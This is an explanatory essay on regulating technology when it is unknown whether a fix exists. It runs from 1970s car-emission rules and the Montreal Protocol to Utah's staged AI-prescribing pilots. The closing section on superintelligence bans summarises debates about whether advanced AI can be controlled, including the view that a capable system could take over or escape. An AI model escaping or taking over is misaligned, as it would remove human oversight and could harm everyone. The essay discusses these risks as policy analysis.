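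Regulating how a model is used works less well when nobody supervises the use. A court sees every brief, and a licensing board can discipline a therapist, but no authority sees what a person asks a chatbot at home. If that person relies on a wrong answer about a medicine, only the developer had a chance to prevent the error.

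## Choosing a strategy when nobody knows whether a fix exists

A regulator usually has to choose a strategy before anyone knows whether engineers can fix the problem, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can wait for a fix that never comes, while the harm continues and companies spend money on research that fails. Or it can restrict a product that engineers could have fixed, so people go without it unnecessarily.

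### Which mistake is easier to undo

EPA and the carmakers argued about this in 1972, when the companies asked to delay the 1975 exhaust limits by a year. George Allen, an EPA enforcement official on the hearing panel, pointed out that EPA could relax a strict limit later if nobody could meet it. But if EPA granted the delay and the technology turned out to exist, companies would already have relied on the weaker limit, and EPA probably could not take it back. On this view, a regulator who doesn't know whether a fix exists should keep the strict limit.

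The D.C. Circuit replied that relaxing the limit late would punish the company that had invested most, because carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model. The judges saw "no remedy" for this. They did not raise this objection to changes that helped every company about equally, such as cutting the lead in petrol.

The judges also thought that a needless delay would do less harm than Allen feared. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that one more year under the 1974 limits would add little pollution. Strict limits could even increase pollution, because buyers who disliked the new cars might keep their old, dirty ones longer.

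Allen's argument therefore works only while companies can still change their plans. A regulator that intends to relax a limit if necessary should decide whether to do so before companies order their machinery, which for the 1975 models meant by about 1972.

A fix can also bring a new harm that nobody discovers until it is too late to switch. In 1975 EPA's administrator, Russell Train, announced that catalytic converters released droplets of sulfuric acid. By then carmakers were almost entirely committed to the converters, according to *Where There's a Will* (1975), a comment in *Environmental Law Reporter*. Later measurements near roads found much less acid than EPA had feared. If the danger had been real, though, carmakers would have had no other device ready.

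### A threshold for forcing a fix

A simple model shows how the costs of the two mistakes affect the choice. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *q* be the chance that industry finds a fix by the deadline if the regulator demands one. Let *F* be the cost of waiting in vain for a fix, and *R* the cost of restricting a product that industry would have fixed. The right choice costs nothing, so:

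- expected cost of forcing = (1 − *q*) × *F*
- expected cost of restricting = *q* × *R*

Forcing is the better choice when *q* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *R*).

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong opening hours for shops. Waiting in vain for a fix would do 30 units of harm, and restricting the chatbot needlessly would do 70. The regulator should demand a fix if the chance of getting one is above 30 ÷ (30 + 70), or 30%. Now suppose the chatbot advises patients on doses of medicine, so that waiting in vain would do 700 units of harm, while needless restriction would still do 70. The threshold rises to 700 ÷ (700 + 70), or about 91%.

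| | Threshold | Cost of forcing if *q* = 0.5 | Cost of restricting if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours (*F* = 30, *R* = 70) | 0.30 | 15 | 35 |
| Medicine doses (*F* = 700, *R* = 70) | 0.91 | 350 | 35 |

A regulator that thinks a fix is as likely to exist as not should therefore require one for the opening hours and restrict the medical advice. It doesn't need to know exactly how bad each mistake would be, because the threshold depends only on how many times worse one is than the other.

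The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about how much proof to require. EPA had come close to demanding that carmakers prove beyond reasonable doubt that the technology was unavailable. The judges required them to show only that this was more likely than not, because they considered wrongly refusing the carmakers' request the worse mistake.

The model also covers damage limitation, which lowers *F*. If pharmacists checked every dose the chatbot recommended and this cut the harm from waiting in vain from 700 to 70, the threshold would fall from 91% to 50%. A regulator that can limit the damage can therefore take a bigger chance on a fix.

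### Where the model breaks down

In the model, *q* depends only on engineering, but in practice the rule itself changes it. Suppose that industry has a 20% chance of fixing the opening hours if nobody requires it to, and a 50% chance under a firm deadline. A regulator that asked engineers whether a fix was coming would be told 20%, which is below the 30% threshold, and would restrict the chatbot. It should instead ask how likely a fix would be if it set a deadline, because that 50% chance is above the threshold.

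Restrictions also affect the odds of finding a fix, but it is hard to say whether they raise or lower them. A company that can no longer sell a product has less money to spend on improving it, but it has a strong reason to find a fix if the regulator has promised to lift the restriction once it does. The Illinois ban on AI therapy contains no such promise.

A deadline raises *q* only if companies believe the regulator will enforce it. Suppose the chance of a fix rises steadily from 20%, when companies are sure the regulator will back down, to 50%, when they are sure it will not. Forcing is then the better choice only if companies think the chance of enforcement is at least one in three. This is a reason to avoid threats that are too drastic to carry out, such as closing General Motors.

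The model's largest gap is that the regulator chooses only once, with the information it has today. In practice, researchers publish results and companies test prototypes, so a regulator that keeps both options open can choose later with better information.

### The value of keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping an option open. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, given that developers can still build on a preserved valley later but nobody can restore it after they build.

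Suppose that developing the valley today is worth 100. Preserving it is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20, and people will learn which in ten years. Preserving it permanently is therefore worth 90 on average, less than developing it today. But if people wait and learn that preservation is worth only 20, they can still develop the valley then, for a gain of, say, 80. This makes waiting worth 120 on average (half of 160 plus half of 80), more than developing today.

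Learning raises the value of leaving the valley alone from 90 to 120, and economists call the difference of 30 its quasi-option value. This value arises because leaving the valley alone keeps the other choice available, while the other choice can't be undone. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The same reasoning can favour a temporary restriction. In the medicine example, restricting the chatbot permanently has an expected cost of 35 when *q* is 0.5. If a one-year restriction costs 10 and the regulator knows by the end of it whether a fix exists, the total cost is only 10, because the regulator can then make the right choice. But if nobody does any research because nobody can sell the product, the regulator will have incurred the cost of 10 without learning whether a fix exists.

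Acting early and waiting can both have irreversible effects. Waiting can permanently harm patients, but money spent on a factory can't be recovered if nobody turns out to need the device it makes. In a 1996 paper on climate change, the economist Charles Kolstad showed that these two kinds of irreversibility support opposite choices. Gases that stay in the air for centuries are a reason to act early, while equipment that companies can't resell is a reason to wait for better information. Allen and the judges disagreed for much the same reason, since he was worried about lost time and they were worried about sunk investment.

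### Safety valves that don't reward the slowest company

A safety valve lets a regulator start with a technology-forcing rule and correct that choice later. The D.C. Circuit observed that a safety valve can also make the original rule easier to enforce.

Much depends on when the law lets companies plead that they cannot comply. *Where There's a Will* recounts how two appeals courts disagreed about this within a week in January 1975. The Third Circuit, in a case about a zinc smelter, ruled that EPA had to reject a state's clean-air plan if the technology to carry it out did not exist. The Seventh Circuit ruled that EPA had to approve such a plan but could consider a company's difficulties later, when setting the company's compliance timetable. The Supreme Court agreed with the Seventh Circuit about approval the following year in *Union Electric*.

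The Seventh Circuit's approach has a practical advantage. When a company argues its case early, the regulator has to rely on forecasts, and a problem at one plant can weaken the rule for everyone. By the time of enforcement, the company has a record of what it tried, and relief for one plant doesn't exempt the others.

Giving one company relief from a standard can hurt the competitors that complied. Congress addressed this in 1977 for makers of heavy engines. A company that misses a new emissions limit can keep selling its engines if it pays a penalty on each one, and EPA must set the penalty high enough to remove the advantage over companies that met the limit. The penalty must also rise over time, so that paying it doesn't become a permanent alternative to compliance.

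In 2012 EPA used this power for Navistar, which had sued over the 1975 limits under its old name, International Harvester. Navistar had tried and failed to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides without the exhaust treatment its competitors used. EPA let it sell the engines if it paid a penalty of up to $1,919 each. Competitors that had paid for the treatment thought the penalty was far too low and sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because EPA had not asked for public comment first. A penalty can solve the problem the judges identified in 1973, but only if the regulator knows how much the other companies spent to comply.

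Companies can plan for a safety valve more easily if they know when the regulator will next review the rule. Carlson and Burtraw conclude in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (2019) that regular, predictable revision helps a rule survive changes of government. They would give an expert agency wide discretion to adapt rules, but with deadlines and a right for citizens to sue, so that the agency doesn't use its discretion to avoid acting. NHTSA repeatedly postponed its own deadlines for the airbag rule, which shows why such limits are needed.

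### The Montreal Protocol's panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, uses a standing panel of experts to decide when a ban should wait. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics cleaning. As companies developed substitutes, governments tightened this to a full ban on production, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

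Some users still had no substitute. In 1992 the governments agreed that a country could ask for an exemption for an "essential use", which had to pass these tests:

- the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society;
- no feasible and acceptable alternative exists;
- the users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes;
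- existing or recycled stocks cannot supply them.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members come from industry, universities and governments, reviews each request and makes a recommendation. The governments then decide at their annual meeting. Exemptions cover a stated quantity for a limited time, so a country that wants to renew one must show again that no alternative exists.

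The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Companies needed years to reformulate them and test the new versions on patients. As replacements arrived, countries withdrew one type of inhaler after another, and the exemptions ended in the mid-2010s. The governments were stricter about halons, which were used to put out fires. They refused all requests to make new halons for 1994, largely because users could recycle existing supplies.

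This arrangement deals with several of the problems EPA faced in 1972. EPA had 60 days and depended mostly on the carmakers' data, while the panel's experts follow an industry for years and include people who have worked in it. The burden of proof is on the user who wants an exemption. A wrong decision does limited damage because it applies to one use and comes up for review.

The panel's members may have interests of their own, and governments don't have to follow its advice. The results were much weaker for methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to sterilise soil. Governments allowed exemptions for it where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which is easier to claim than a threat to health. In 2005, when the ban took effect in rich countries, the United States was still allowed to use 37% as much as in 1991, mostly for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries.

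The switch to new inhalers succeeded, but it also raised costs for patients. The new inhalers were under patent, and the ban removed cheap generics from American pharmacies. Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2015 that insured patients' average payment for an albuterol inhaler rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. A panel that asks only whether a substitute exists can overlook how much it costs the people who need it.

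### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a restriction that loosens as evidence accumulates. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can try out AI products under supervision. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. In October, another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne.

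Both pilots limit the AI to tasks where a mistake should do little damage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's system treats only adults, cannot prescribe pills and does not cover severe acne. It chooses from approved treatments using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's system can renew any of 191 common drugs, but no controlled substances.

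A physician's involvement then decreases in stages. The figures for Doctronic come from its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Physician's role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
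| Reviews decisions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly |

Each agreement lasts 12 months, and either the state or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time for any reason. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for such harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a reason to be careful even where no physician is checking.

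In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That addresses the board's concern about the first stage, but not about the later stages, in which the AI acts before anyone has checked. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulation.

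After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where physicians had disagreed with Doctronic's system, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor-to-moderate at most. But hired testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. The office also acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, and most measurements of benefit were not due until later stages.

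State permission may also not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, said that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and that federal law may require such a system to be approved by the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

### What a sample of decisions can reveal

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians agree. If they agree 90% of the time, 96% is excellent, but if they agree 99% of the time, the system is noticeably worse than a colleague. In its guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state office therefore asks companies to publish both rates. It also asks for the results that led to each new stage. Doctronic's proposal lists the rates the company will measure, including agreement with physicians, but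 sets no minimum for the system to reach.

The number of patients limits what the reviews can detect. The table shows the chance of finding at least one error, assuming a weekly sample of 20, one decision per patient, and a reviewer who notices every error.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% | 64% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
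| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |

If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that figure falls to about 0.6%. To show that errors happen less than once in 10,000 decisions, the state would need about 30,000 decisions without an error.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they overlook 30% of them, as radiologists did with rare cancers, the chance of catching at least one error among the first 100 patients, at a 1% error rate, falls from 63% to about 50%. Some errors may be undetectable to the reviewer, since a physician who sees the same photographs as the AI could miss the same skin cancer.

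These numbers are adequate for acne cream, where most errors would cause a rash or result in a treatment that doesn't work. They would be far too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000 if the AI chose wrongly. A regulator should therefore base the length of each stage on the harm it needs to rule out, which may mean thousands of patients for a dangerous drug.

Weekly samples are also slow to reveal a rise in errors. If a software update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, more than half of the weekly samples of 20 would still contain no errors. And patients outside the sample get no protection from the review. The state could return to full review for a few hundred patients after every major update.

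### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Staged trials work because early mistakes are small and the regulator can stop the trial. Some researchers think neither would be true of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing such systems until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

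This restriction would end once the evidence was good enough, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the statement doesn't specify who would judge the evidence or what test it would have to pass. Governments could therefore agree to the statement and still disagree about whether developers had met its conditions.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the US Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. That month Casar prioritized a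 narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Some supporters of a ban believe that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues this in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A car that works out what the passenger wants may drive to a rest area, and one that acts on its own view of what is good for him may take him to a gym. Yampolskiy argues that the better the machine's judgement becomes, the less control the person has, so people can't have both full control and full safety. He adds that nobody has proved control to be possible, and that developers should have to prove it before they proceed.

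Other arguments draw on the theory of computation. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Like the proofs about hallucination, this result leaves open whether engineers can verify the particular systems they choose to build. Yampolskiy's example is likewise a more convincing argument against perfect control than against control that is good enough, since most passengers would be happy with a car that stopped at the next safe place.

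In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that control may be achievable in principle, but they argue that developers can't rely on learning from failures, as engineers normally do. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to do so will be a new situation, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be able to try again. In the threshold model, that mistake is permanent and *F* is enormous.

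Researchers who expect a solution dispute the comparison with a single untested attempt. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, repeat any experiment and reward exactly the behaviour they want, none of which parents or governments can do with people. Belrose and Pope expect these methods to improve along with the models. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the problem was unsolved but looked increasingly solvable.

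Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, with a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both had left. No law required OpenAI to keep to its timetable, so the team's end is little evidence of whether the problem can be solved, but it shows how weak a company's self-imposed deadline is.

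Under the threshold model, even optimists might support a ban. Someone who gives control a 90% chance of success should favour going ahead only if losing control would be less than nine times as bad as a needless ban. At 99%, the threshold rises to 99 times. Many people would consider human extinction more than 99 times as bad as a needless ban.

But a needless ban could also do great harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, which might cure ageing and disease, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. People who also count future generations would usually be more cautious, since extinction would deprive those generations of everything, while a delay would do them little harm.

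The model also assumes that a ban works. If other countries ignored the ban and it removed only 60% of the danger, the threshold in the medicine example would fall from 91% to 86%. Enforcement may be feasible for now because training the most advanced AI models takes huge data centres, which few companies can afford. It would become harder if researchers learned to train equally capable models on less hardware.

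Timing also matters, because a ban has quasi-option value only if researchers learn something while it lasts. An early ban prevents more of the danger, but it might leave them studying systems too unlike the ones that worry them. Bostrom suggests that it would often be best to develop powerful systems quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying them. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that far too late, because a system powerful enough to be worth studying might already be able to escape.
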